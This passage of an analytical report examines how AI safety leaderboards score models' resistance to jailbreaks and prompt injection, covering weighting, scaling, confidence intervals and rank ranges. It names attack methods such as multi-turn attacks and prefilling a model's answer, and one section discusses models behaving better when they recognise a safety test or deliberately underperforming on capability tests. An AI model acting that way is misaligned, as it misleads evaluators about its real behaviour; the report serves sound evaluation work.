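Someone who wanted either model to win could find a reasonable scoring rule that favors it, so the rule should depend on how the model will be used. A company that sorts incoming emails one at a time has good reason to put most of the weight on resistance to single-turn attacks, but a company that runs a chatbot doesn't, because its users can continue the conversation.

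### Choosing the components

A composite score can't reflect anything its components leave out. The data behind Cisco's leaderboard covers more than 100 models but lists only two attack techniques, jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. In both, the user types the attack. The data includes no indirect prompt injection. It also includes no harmless requests, so a program that refused every message would score 100.

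The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 avoids this problem by including harmless requests. It combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common attacks. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These exclusions make the scores easier to defend but of little use to a company worried about privacy.

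RiskRubric, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is much broader. As Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, describes it, the original version graded models on six "pillars":

- **Transparency:** published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms
- **Reliability:** how much answers vary when testers repeat a prompt
- **Security:** resistance to prompt injection, jailbreaks and hostile code
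- **Privacy:** leaks of training data and willingness to ask for personal data
- **Safety:** handling of harmful requests
- **Reputation:** the model's history and improvement over time.

Only the security and safety pillars focus on the behaviour that red teaming tests, so a high overall grade could come partly from good documentation.

Some composites also include general ability. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 57 safety datasets and combined each model's safety score with a capability score to encourage developers to improve both. But under its formula, a model with 70% for safety and 80% for capability gets a composite score of 74.5, while one with 80% for safety and 50% for capability gets 61.9. The less safe model ranks higher, so the safety score alone is a better basis for comparing safety.

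Components can also overlap. If a leaderboard averages three jailbreak tests and one test of harmless requests, jailbreaks make up 75% of the score even though every test has equal weight. Averaging the three jailbreak tests first, then averaging that result with the harmless-request test, would give each category half the weight.

### Scaling the results

Two components with equal weights can affect a ranking very differently. If every model gets nearly the same result on one test, that test adds about the same number of points to every composite score and hardly changes the ranking.

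This happens when Cisco's leaderboard formula is applied to the results of its earlier study of eight open-weight models. Single-turn resistance varied by only 16 percentage points across the models, while multi-turn resistance varied by 67. The table also shows the effect of first applying min-max scaling, which stretches each component to run from 0 for the worst model to 100 for the best.

| Model | Equal-weight score | Equal-weight score after scaling |
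|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 79.4 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.0 | 90 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 72.1 | 80 |
| Phi-4 | 69.7 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 51.1 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 48.1 | 21 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 42.6 | 0 |

Without scaling, the models rank in the same order as they do on multi-turn resistance alone, even though single-turn results make up half of the formula. After scaling, Gemma falls from first place to fourth and Qwen3-32B overtakes DeepSeek v3.1.

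Scaling, however, makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the test, so adding one very weak model can change every model's score and sometimes the ranking. Unscaled percentages are easier to interpret and stay the same when the list of models grows. A publisher who uses them should check how much each component varies before describing the weights as equal.

Percentages also treat equal differences as equally important. Reducing the attack success rate from 50% to 41% adds nine points of resistance, and so does reducing it from 10% to 1%, but the second change makes successful attacks ten times rarer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by what an attacker would have to spend. That amount is meaningful by itself, so the leaderboard avoids this problem.

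### Measuring the drop under attack

The industry consortium MLCommons uses the difference between two results instead of their average. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines

Resilience Gap = safety score without attacks − safety score under attack

MLCommons first measures a model's safety with an existing benchmark, which is AILuminate for text models. It then applies a standard set of jailbreaks, such as role-play and encodings, and scores both sets of answers with the same automated evaluator, so that a change of evaluator can't contribute to the difference in scores. The average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. The average score of five models that accept images as well as text fell by 25.27 points.

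The gap between a model's safety scores with and without attacks is useful for measuring what the attacks add, but it can be a misleading way to rank models. If one model falls from 95% to 75% and another from 50% to 45%, the gaps are 20 and 5 points. The second model looks four times as resilient because it started with a lower score, even though it is far less safe both with and without an attack. Readers therefore need both scores, and the score under attack is usually more important for choosing a model.

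### Setting the weights

RiskRubric is unusual in publishing the weights used in its composite score. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives them for the original and second versions. The second version replaces the reputation pillar with "excessive agency", which measures whether a system stays within its assigned limits.

| Pillar | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 25% | 20% |
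| Privacy | 20% | 16% |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | 15% | 16% |
| Transparency | 15% | 16% |
| Excessive agency | Not included | 16% |
| Reputation | 5% | Dropped |

Each pillar has a score from 0 to 100. If the total is a simple weighted sum, a model that gets 40 for security and 90 for everything else would score 77.5 with the original weights and 80 with the new ones, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. Comparing scores across the two versions therefore can't show whether a model has improved. Catteddu adds that the new version will adjust its scoring to the type of service, because an agent and a bare model present different risks.

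Artificial Analysis combines a model's rate of refusing harmful requests with its rate of answering harmless ones in what it calls a refusal-weighted mean, so refusals count for more. The type of mean also affects the score. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, an ordinary average would give 67 to a model that refused everything and 33 to one that answered everything, while a harmonic mean would give both zero.

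Pooling the results without setting weights still weights each type of attack by how many times it was run. In Cisco's latest study, each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks. Counting every attack equally would give the single-turn results 81% of the weight, only because single messages are easier to send in large numbers.

### Accounting for the difficulty of an attack

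An attack success rate counts a failure against a crude attack the same as a failure against a sophisticated one. The security company F5 tries to correct this with its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, CASI distinguishes simple attacks from complex ones and accounts for a model's "Defensive Breaking Point", which is the easiest successful attack and the least computing power it needs.

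Giving easy attacks more weight could help, as an invented example shows. Model N fails against 20% of easy attacks and no hard ones, while Model P fails against no easy attacks and 20% of hard ones. If a test uses equal numbers of easy and hard attacks, both models have an attack success rate of 10%. If each easy attack counts three times as much as a hard one, the rates become 15% for N and 5% for P. N's higher rate seems right because more people could carry out the attacks that work on it.

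CASI also accounts for the severity and impact of the harm. F5 Labs, the company's research group, says it weights and aggregates the outcomes, but its description doesn't give the weights, so it is unclear how CASI would compare a model that gives minor help after a crude attack with one that gives dangerous help after a very difficult attack.

F5's second measure, the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS), comes from attacks by teams of AI agents that adapt over many steps. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

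- how sophisticated an attacker must be
- how long the system withstands a sustained attack
- how much failed attacks reveal about its defences.

F5 doesn't give weights for these parts either.

A model's ARS and CASI scores can differ widely. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) reports that the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.04 on ARS but 58 on CASI, and recommends treating the two as separate signals. The model averaged only 16% on ordinary performance benchmarks, so its ARS may be high partly because it can't carry out the steps of a complicated attack.

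The same article gives Qwen3.5-4B a CASI score of 80, apparently from an earlier round of testing. F5 warns that scores can change because providers update their models and filters without changing the name. But published weights stay the same, so a drop from 80 to 58 for an open-weight model more likely comes from new attack prompts or a change in how F5 ran it. This makes CASI scores from different months hard to compare, even for the same model, and long-term progress hard to interpret. An earlier leaderboard from CalypsoAI, which F5 later bought, gave the best Qwen model 63, while Qwen 3.8-Max now has 92.31. Some of that increase is probably real, but the test has changed too.

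F5 also publishes a "risk-to-performance ratio" for each model. In the top ten of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, all ten values match this formula to two decimal places:

(0.6 × CASI + 0.4 × performance) ÷ 100

If this inference from the numbers is correct, the "ratio" is a weighted average, and a model can raise it by becoming more capable without becoming more secure. Claude Sonnet 5 has the highest CASI score in the top ten, 98.00, but the second-lowest ratio because its performance score is only 23.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest ratio but ranks eighth on CASI.

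### Averages, distances and worst cases

With an ordinary average, a good result can make up for a bad one. *Libra-Leaderboard* limits this by measuring how far a model is from a perfect result. With safety x and capability y on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

1 − √{[(1 − x)² + (1 − y)²] / 2}

Squaring the shortfalls makes one large weakness count for more than two moderate ones. A model that scores 0.9 and 0.5 has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on both, but this formula gives the first 0.64 and the second 0.70.

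The harmonic mean penalises weak results even more heavily. To rank guardrails, HiveTrace uses it to combine the share of harmful content that a guardrail catches in each dataset with the share of safe content that it lets through. A guardrail that catches 99% of harmful content but also blocks half of the safe content scores 66, compared with 74.5 under an ordinary average. HiveTrace then takes the harmonic mean of the dataset scores in each group, so that high scores on easy datasets don't mask a poor result on a hard one.

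A worst-case rule goes further and ignores everything except the weakest result. Li, Zhen and colleagues combined a worst-case rule with an average to rank their 32 open models. They used five public sets of harmful requests. On each set, they ran every model with no added attack and with four variants of an attack that supplies the beginning of a compliant line of reasoning. They kept the highest attack success rate for each set and averaged the five:

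model's score = (1/5) × Σ over datasets of [highest attack success rate on that dataset]

The composite score depends on whether evaluators take the worst result across attacks before or after averaging across datasets. Suppose one attack succeeds on 80% of requests in the first dataset and 20% in the second, while another attack does the reverse. Taking the worst result on each dataset and then averaging gives 80%. Averaging each attack's results across the datasets and then taking the worst gives 50%. The first method fits an attacker who can choose a different attack for each kind of request, and the second fits one who must use the same attack throughout.

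The most effective attack largely determines a worst-case score. In Li, Zhen and colleagues' tests, adding text to the end of the user's prompt raised attack success rates by only about 3% to 5%, far less than writing the start of the model's answer did. Their ranking therefore probably depends mainly on how models respond when an attacker writes the start of the answer. That matters when attackers can run the model themselves, but much less for a chatbot whose users can only send messages.

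If the judge makes many mistakes on one dataset, a worst-case rule that simply takes the minimum can let those mistakes decide a model's whole score, while an average would dilute them. Each added test can also lower a model's minimum but never raise it, so models scored on different numbers of tests shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

### Grade bands

Many leaderboards convert the score into a label. Cisco calls 85 to 100 "Excellent", 70 to 84 "Good", 50 to 69 "Fair" and 0 to 49 "Poor". RiskRubric uses letters from A to F.

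Labels are easy to remember, but they exaggerate some differences and hide others. Cisco gives the same label to models that score 70 and 84, but a different one to a model that scores 85. Phi-4 scores 69.7 in the table of open-weight models, which falls between the ranges for "Fair" and "Good", so its label depends on rounding.

The labels can also make results seem better than they are. Qwen3-32B would be rated "Fair" with a score of 50.6, although attacks succeeded in 86% of its conversations. Changing the weights can change a label. Models A and B would both be "Fair" under equal weights, but with 70% of the weight on single-turn attacks, A would become "Good" and B would remain "Fair".

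A band is more useful when its boundary has a practical meaning. For example, a bank might decide not to deploy a model that helps with more than 2% of fraud requests. None of the publishers explains its boundaries in terms of a decision like this.

### Single-turn and multi-turn results for closed models

Cisco's May 2026 report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), compared 15 closed models and tested how much a ranking changes when both kinds of attack are included. Its text gives both attack success rates for nine of the models, and the last column applies the leaderboard's formula to those rates.

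| Model | Single-turn attacks succeeded | Multi-turn attacks succeeded | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 85.9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 79.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 54.3 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 53.8 |
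| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 52.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 38.8 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models but ranked sixth of these nine on single messages. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on single messages and slightly worse in conversation. All three Nova models did better in conversation than on single messages, whereas all eight open-weight models in Cisco's earlier study did worse. A single-turn test therefore can't reliably predict how a model will do in conversation, or even whether it will do better or worse.

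Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite have nearly the same score when single-message and conversational attacks count equally, although Gemini was much better at resisting single-message attacks and Nova Lite was much better at resisting conversational ones. Pooling all the attacks would put 81% of the weight on single messages and give Gemini a score of about 71 and Nova Lite about 43.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. Eight of the 15 models would need one. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose models for further testing, but it is a poor measure of danger because it flags Nova 2 Lite, the model with the best multi-turn result.

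The size of the gap also depends on how hard each test is. Cisco deliberately included single-turn prompts that often succeed, so its rates don't measure how common successful attacks are in ordinary use. An easier set of single-turn prompts would have widened the gap for Gemini and narrowed it for Nova Lite. The changes in rank are better evidence than the gaps, because a test that was simply harder for every model wouldn't change their order.

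### What publishers disclose and what they sell

Several of these scores come from companies that sell protection against the weaknesses the scores measure. Cisco intends its findings to inform its AI Defense product as well as its leaderboard, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). F5 promotes its red-teaming service in the article that introduces CASI. CIO Influence reports that outside companies run the tests for RiskRubric's second version, and that one of them, Tumeryk, sells RiskRubric assessments.

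A commercial interest doesn't make a score wrong, but it makes it more important that outsiders can check the calculation. They can do so to very different degrees:

- **Cisco** publishes the formula, the bands and detailed results, but the single-turn prompts in its earlier study came from a private database. Conley and Chang also don't explain how much of the labelling people did and how much was automated.
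- **F5** publishes the scores as data and names the components of CASI and ARS. Without the weights, nobody can recalculate either score from the results of individual attacks.
- **RiskRubric** publishes the pillar weights. A methodology document from the Cloud Security Alliance describes how impact, likelihood and attack success rates enter the risk scores. The ratings are free to browse, but at launch Sima promised the full test data only to enterprise users.
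- **MLCommons** gives the formula for its gap and the average results. Its announcement doesn't list scores for individual models, and it planned public leaderboards for a later version.
- **Libra-Leaderboard** publishes its formula, its evaluation code and a table of results by dataset. Its developers planned to replace some of the test items every quarter and release the old ones, which would let outsiders check past scores without exposing the current test.

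Artificial Analysis has a different potential conflict of interest. It developed the risk categories behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, and its other partners include Reflection, all of which build models. Industry partners also helped identify which harms the index should cover first. Their involvement brings expertise, but it gives companies with models to sell some influence over what the index tests.

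Alongside each score, RiskRubric's second version will publish a confidence index based on how many testing companies contributed. Agreement between companies would be more reassuring if they used different prompts and judges, since they might otherwise make the same mistakes.

### The case for a single number

Choosing a model means weighing its strengths against its weaknesses, and a composite score makes that weighing explicit. A buyer who looks at 20 separate results also weighs them, but may do so inconsistently and will find the decision hard to explain to others. Catteddu reports that RiskRubric's grades have proved useful in buying and deploying models.

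A fixed formula also limits selective reporting. A developer with 20 results can advertise only the best three, but it can't drop the others from a composite whose formula and components were set before the test. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on the same five benchmarks, partly because developers tended to report a narrow selection of safety tests, which made their models hard to compare.

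These are good reasons to use a composite score to draw up a shortlist, but weaker reasons to base the final choice on it.

### The case for a profile

A profile lists the components side by side. Its main advantage is that it shows which weakness a user would have to deal with. A company choosing between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite would learn almost nothing from scores of 54.3 and 53.8, but it could see from the separate results whether to worry more about single messages or long conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance itself recommends using RiskRubric's pillar scores to decide which safeguards to add, such as stricter input checks for a model that is easy to hijack with planted instructions.

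Scores can differ more between subjects than between models. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, while the subject averages ranged from 24.3% for privacy and impersonation to 95.7% for misinformation. Even the model with the best overall score could therefore be a poor choice for work that involves personal data. On *Libra-Leaderboard*, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked first for safety with an average of 0.90 but scored only 0.25 on keeping its hidden instructions secret.

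Dividing results into too many categories makes each figure unreliable. Cisco's multi-turn tests cover about 100 kinds of harm, but Conley and Chang made only about five attacks per model on most of them, so a single success changes the result by about 20 percentage points. They advise readers to treat such figures as leads for further testing. A profile with five or six well-tested components is more useful than one with a hundred components tested only a few times each.

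Most buyers will do best by using the profile first and the composite second. They set a minimum for each component that matters, remove the models that fall short, and rank the rest by a composite weighted for the intended use. A company that requires at least 50% resistance in conversation would rule out Model A, however well it handles single messages. If the company also requires the model to answer 80% of harmless requests, it would rule out Model B too and need to find another model or add safeguards.

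### Testing whether a ranking depends on its weights

A publisher can check how much the weights matter without running new tests. It can first look for pairs in which one model is at least as good as the other on every component and better on at least one. No choice of positive weights can reverse the order of such a pair in a weighted average. Among the eight open-weight models in Cisco's earlier study, 21 of the 28 pairs are like this. For example, Mistral Large-2 ranks last under any positive weights.

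For each remaining pair, the publisher can calculate the weight at which the order changes. With two components, the single-turn weight at which two models tie is

w = multi-turn lead of one model ÷ (its multi-turn lead + the other model's single-turn lead)

Model B leads Model A by 25 points in conversation, and A leads B by 20 points on single messages. Their composite scores tie when w, the weight on single messages, is 25 ÷ (25 + 20), or about 56%. Cisco's choice of 50% is close to that, so a small increase in w would put A ahead of B.

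The ranking of the open-weight models is more stable. As the single-turn weight rises from zero, the order stays the same until 55%, when Qwen3-32B overtakes DeepSeek v3.1. At 61%, gpt-oss-20b overtakes Gemma for first place, and the next change comes at 74%. The exact weight therefore doesn't affect the order if single messages get no more than half of the total, but gpt-oss-20b ranks first if they get two thirds.

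With three or more components, it is easier to try many random sets of weights and count how often each model comes first. If harmless requests are the third component, A beats B with about 75% of possible sets of weights. This doesn't mean that A has a 75% chance of being safer, because some of those sets would make no sense for a given use. A publisher should set a plausible range for each weight before seeing the results, then report which models change rank within those ranges.

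The publisher should also repeat the ranking with each component left out, with and without scaling, and with another rule for combining the components, such as the harmonic mean. In the example of A and B, adding harmless requests matters more than any fine adjustment. If the two kinds of attack start with equal weights, giving harmless requests 8% of the total weight is enough to put A ahead.

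## Uncertainty, ranking and what a report must disclose

A ranking that holds under every reasonable set of weights can still be due to chance, because a tester tries only a sample of the requests an attacker might make. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate, which needs a margin of error.

### Telling a difference from chance

Suppose attacks succeed on 12% of 400 requests to Model Q and on 15% of 400 requests to Model R, and all the requests are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for comparing two such rates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

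(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of requests. If the tester repeated the test many times with new requests, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Here the interval is 3 ± 4.7 percentage points, or −1.7 to 7.7. It includes zero, so the test doesn't establish which model is safer. It doesn't show that they are equally safe either, since a 7-point lead for Q would also fit the results.

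Checking whether the two models' own intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a difference. With rates of 12% and 17%, the separate intervals overlap between about 13% and 15%, but the interval for the difference is 5 ± 4.9 points, which just excludes zero.

The tester can work out in advance how many requests she needs. To detect a true difference d with 80% power, meaning in 80% of tests of that size, each model needs about

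n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For Q and R this comes to about 2,000 requests per model. With 400, she would detect a true 3-point difference only about a quarter of the time.

Detecting changes in the rate of rare failures requires larger tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model. A test with 400 prompts, the size of HarmBench, would detect that fall 19% of the time.

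### Running the same requests on both models

The tester can compare the two models much more precisely by sending the same 400 requests to both. Models tend to fail on many of the same requests, and only the requests on which they differ help determine which model is safer.

Suppose attacks succeed against both models on 40 requests, against Q alone on 8 and against R alone on 20. The rates are still 12% and 15%, but the standard error of the difference is now

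√{[(8 + 20)/400 − 0.03²] / 400} = 1.3 points

The interval shrinks to 3 ± 2.6 points, which excludes zero, so R is probably the less safe model. About 600 shared requests would give 80% power, compared with 2,000 separate ones for each model. The gain from sharing requests depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If attacks succeeded against both models on only 20 requests, the margin would be ± 4.0 points.

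Sampling several answers to each request also helps, because it averages out the randomness in individual answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Beyond ten answers, only adding questions reduces it much further. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour the test measures.

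### Variants of one request

Many test sets contain several versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The number of requests then overstates the amount of evidence. The usual correction is

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results on those versions are. If the 400 requests are 40 ideas in ten versions each and ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 210 independent requests, and the margin for Q and R grows from 4.7 points to about 6.5. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 40. In real tests of reading comprehension, where several questions concern one passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error could be three times the uncorrected one.

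Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The share of prompts with a harmful result is probably between 0.3% and 3.1%, but readers cannot calculate the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to someone who receives a single response.

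### What zero successes can establish

The rule of three, which FAR.AI used for its lower bounds on cost, also applies here. If n independent trials produce no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same rule for drug trials in which no patient had a particular side effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

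If there are zero successes in 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench test set, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures but not about rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still get a perfect result on 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 3,000 prompts.

A perfect result is also weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Suppose attacks succeed on none of 400 requests to one model and on three of 400 to another. Two equally safe models would show a difference at least that large by chance about a quarter of the time.

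Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial, not a hundred. Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour, to show that the test can detect it. This is easier with open-weight models, because the tester can use a copy that no longer refuses. If the attack fails against that copy too, its failure against the original is not evidence of safety.

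### A range of ranks

The more models a report compares, the more likely it is to find a false difference. Eight models make 28 pairs, so testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average if all eight were equally safe. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of runs. In a real comparison of six models on general knowledge, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of comparisons, and 3 did after it. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction.

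A range of ranks makes this uncertainty visible. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one by testing every pair, correcting for the number of tests, and counting. If rank 1 is the safest, then

- best possible rank = 1 + the number of models that are significantly safer
- worst possible rank = the total number of models − the number that are significantly less safe.

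The method can be used on Cisco's single-turn results because each published percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 1,024 prompts. The table uses Holm's correction, which applies the strictest threshold to the clearest difference and a slightly looser one to each difference after it.

| Model | Successful attacks out of 1,024 | Rank by score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 65 | 1 (tied) | 1–3 |
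| Phi-4 | 65 | 1 (tied) | 1–3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 76 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 130 | 4 | 4–6 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 157 | 5 | 4–7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 171 | 6 | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 185 | 7 | 5–8 |
| Mistral Large-2 | 225 | 8 | 7–8 |

Three models are significantly safer than Qwen3-32B and two, DeepSeek and Mistral, are significantly less safe, so its rank ranges from 4 to 6. The top three models are clearly ahead of the other five, but the order within the top three is unknown. These ranges assume independent prompts. They are probably too narrow if many prompts share a technique, and perhaps too wide if every model received the same prompts.

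The ranges also depend on what the tester wants to generalise to. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on questions from 57 subjects. The models were clearly distinguishable when they counted every answer as a separate observation, but when they counted each subject as one observation, which is the right choice for predicting results on new subjects, the ranges overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. A safety tester who wants to generalise to kinds of harm outside the test should treat each kind of harm as one observation.

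A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The tester can choose a margin beforehand, such as 2 points, and count one model as safer only if its lead is significantly larger than that.

A popular shortcut for estimating uncertainty in rankings is to resample the results many times and record each model's rank each time. In simulations with tied models, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that nominal 95% ranges made this way contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for ranges based on pairwise tests.

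### What reviews found about common practice

Few researchers report this kind of uncertainty. In a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kaur examined nine public safety disclosures for frontier models and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

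Safety tests also tend to be small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that some researchers use only 40 or 50, often without explaining how they chose them. Even with 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests have advantages. Some attacks take hundreds of thousands of computations per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a large difference. If attacks succeed on 5 of 50 requests to one model and 30 of 50 to another, the ranking is clear. Beyer and colleagues suggest that every test set include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, with the full set reserved for headline claims.

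A confidence interval accounts only for chance, and error from the test set-up can be larger. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of template, precision and filtering, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues scored each of eight attacks in different ways. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, at 96%, when they searched answers for refusal phrases, and last, at 2.7%, when a model judged the content. Many of the answers that the phrase search counted as successes had only translated the request back into English.

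### Changes in models and tests

A new version of a model can be safer in one field and less safe in another. With expert guidance, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in each of the other four fields. A ranking should therefore give each model's exact version and test date, as theirs does.

Ulurmak and Kurban note that regularly replacing a test's items makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also makes scores from different years hard to compare. They suggest keeping some items fixed and renewing the rest. Testers can also run an old open-weight model on the new version of the test under the same settings as before. If its score falls by ten points, the test has become harder.

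Public leaderboards add results continually, and people check them repeatedly. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out that ordinary rank ranges are valid for only one look at the data. Someone who keeps checking until two models appear to differ has more than a 5% chance of finding a false difference. The paper proposes ranges that remain valid however often people look.

### Models that recognise a test

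A model might look safer in tests than it is in use, either because it behaves better when it recognises a safety test or because it deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that models can change their answers strategically when given a fictitious description of their situation, and raise the possibility of studying a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

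Models may find test prompts easy to recognise. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't prove that models can tell tests from real attacks, because real attacks may look more like the test prompts than ordinary queries do.

If a model refuses whenever it detects a test, more test prompts add almost no information after the first refusal. A better check is to write each request twice, once in the usual style of a test and once as it might appear in ordinary work, and compare the refusal rates. With an open-weight model, the tester can also read any written reasoning for signs that the model is treating the request as a possible test.

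### Testers with a commercial interest

According to its disclaimer, Cisco's study is partly meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions", which Cisco sells. A security vendor benefits when every model looks vulnerable, but usually has little reason to care which one ranks first. Cisco's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to question the high attack success rates than the ranking. A developer that tests its own model against competitors' models cares most about the ranking.

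Kaur, who works at the company APIsec Research Labs, argues that better statistics can't remove such conflicts and that independent evaluators should assess a test's design as well as its results. Testers can also publish their categories, sample sizes and decision rules in advance. This prevents a company from running several analyses and reporting the most convenient one, but it doesn't stop the company from designing a favourable test.

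### Proposals for common standards

Ulurmak and Kurban found no single safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently across leading models. They say a protocol must specify at least six things: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts are allowed, how the judge decides, how the model handles harmless requests, and which version and settings were tested.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, how easily people can bypass them, and how capable the model is afterwards. They would do this for each major way they offer the model. They would also strengthen the requirements as models become more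 capable and give vetted researchers wider access. The report also outlines "safeguard levels" for judging whether protection is adequate against different kinds of attacker. It has not had formal peer review.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, from Timm and colleagues, sets a pass mark instead. A model passes if no known or easily found version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably gets it to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model, so a model that passes may still be insecure. Failing shows that the developer has not used defences that its competitors already have.

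Both proposals fit closed models better than open-weight ones, because FAR.AI recommends layers of filters and GovAI's framework covers access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI's idea of separate results for each deployment would still be useful. An open-weight model would need at least one set of results for the bare weights and another for retrained weights, and companies that host the model could add results with their own filters.

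### A checklist, applied to Cisco's study

The questions below apply to any published ranking. The answers are for the November 2025 study by Chang and colleagues.

| Question | Cisco's study |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker do? | Clear: send single messages or hold a conversation, without changing the weights |
| Which versions, settings and guardrails did the testers use? | Partly clear: they name the models but give no sampling settings, and did not know what guardrails were present |
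| Did every model get the same requests? | Unclear: they drew 1,024 prompts per model at random from a private database |
| How many attempts did the attacker get? | Partly clear: one message, or a conversation averaging 5 to 10 turns with no stated limit |
| How often is the judge wrong about each model? | Not reported, though they acknowledge possible errors in both directions |
| How many trials and successes were there? | Clear for single messages, unclear for conversations |
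| Did they allow for related requests? | Not reported, although they tried five strategies on each harmful aim |
| Are there confidence intervals or ranges of ranks? | No |
| Did they measure over-refusal and capability? | No |
| Did they test retrained weights? | No |
| Did they check whether models recognised the test? | Not reported |
| Did they repeat the test? | Not reported, and they warn that a repeat may give different results |
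| Who ran the test, and what do they sell? | Clear: Cisco, using its own testing product |

The single-turn results can separate the top three models from the rest if the judge was about equally accurate on all eight. The conversation results are harder to assess because the number of trials is unclear. Gemma led gpt-oss-20b by 13.8 points, with a margin of error of about ±16 if each model had 62 conversations and ±6 if each had 499.

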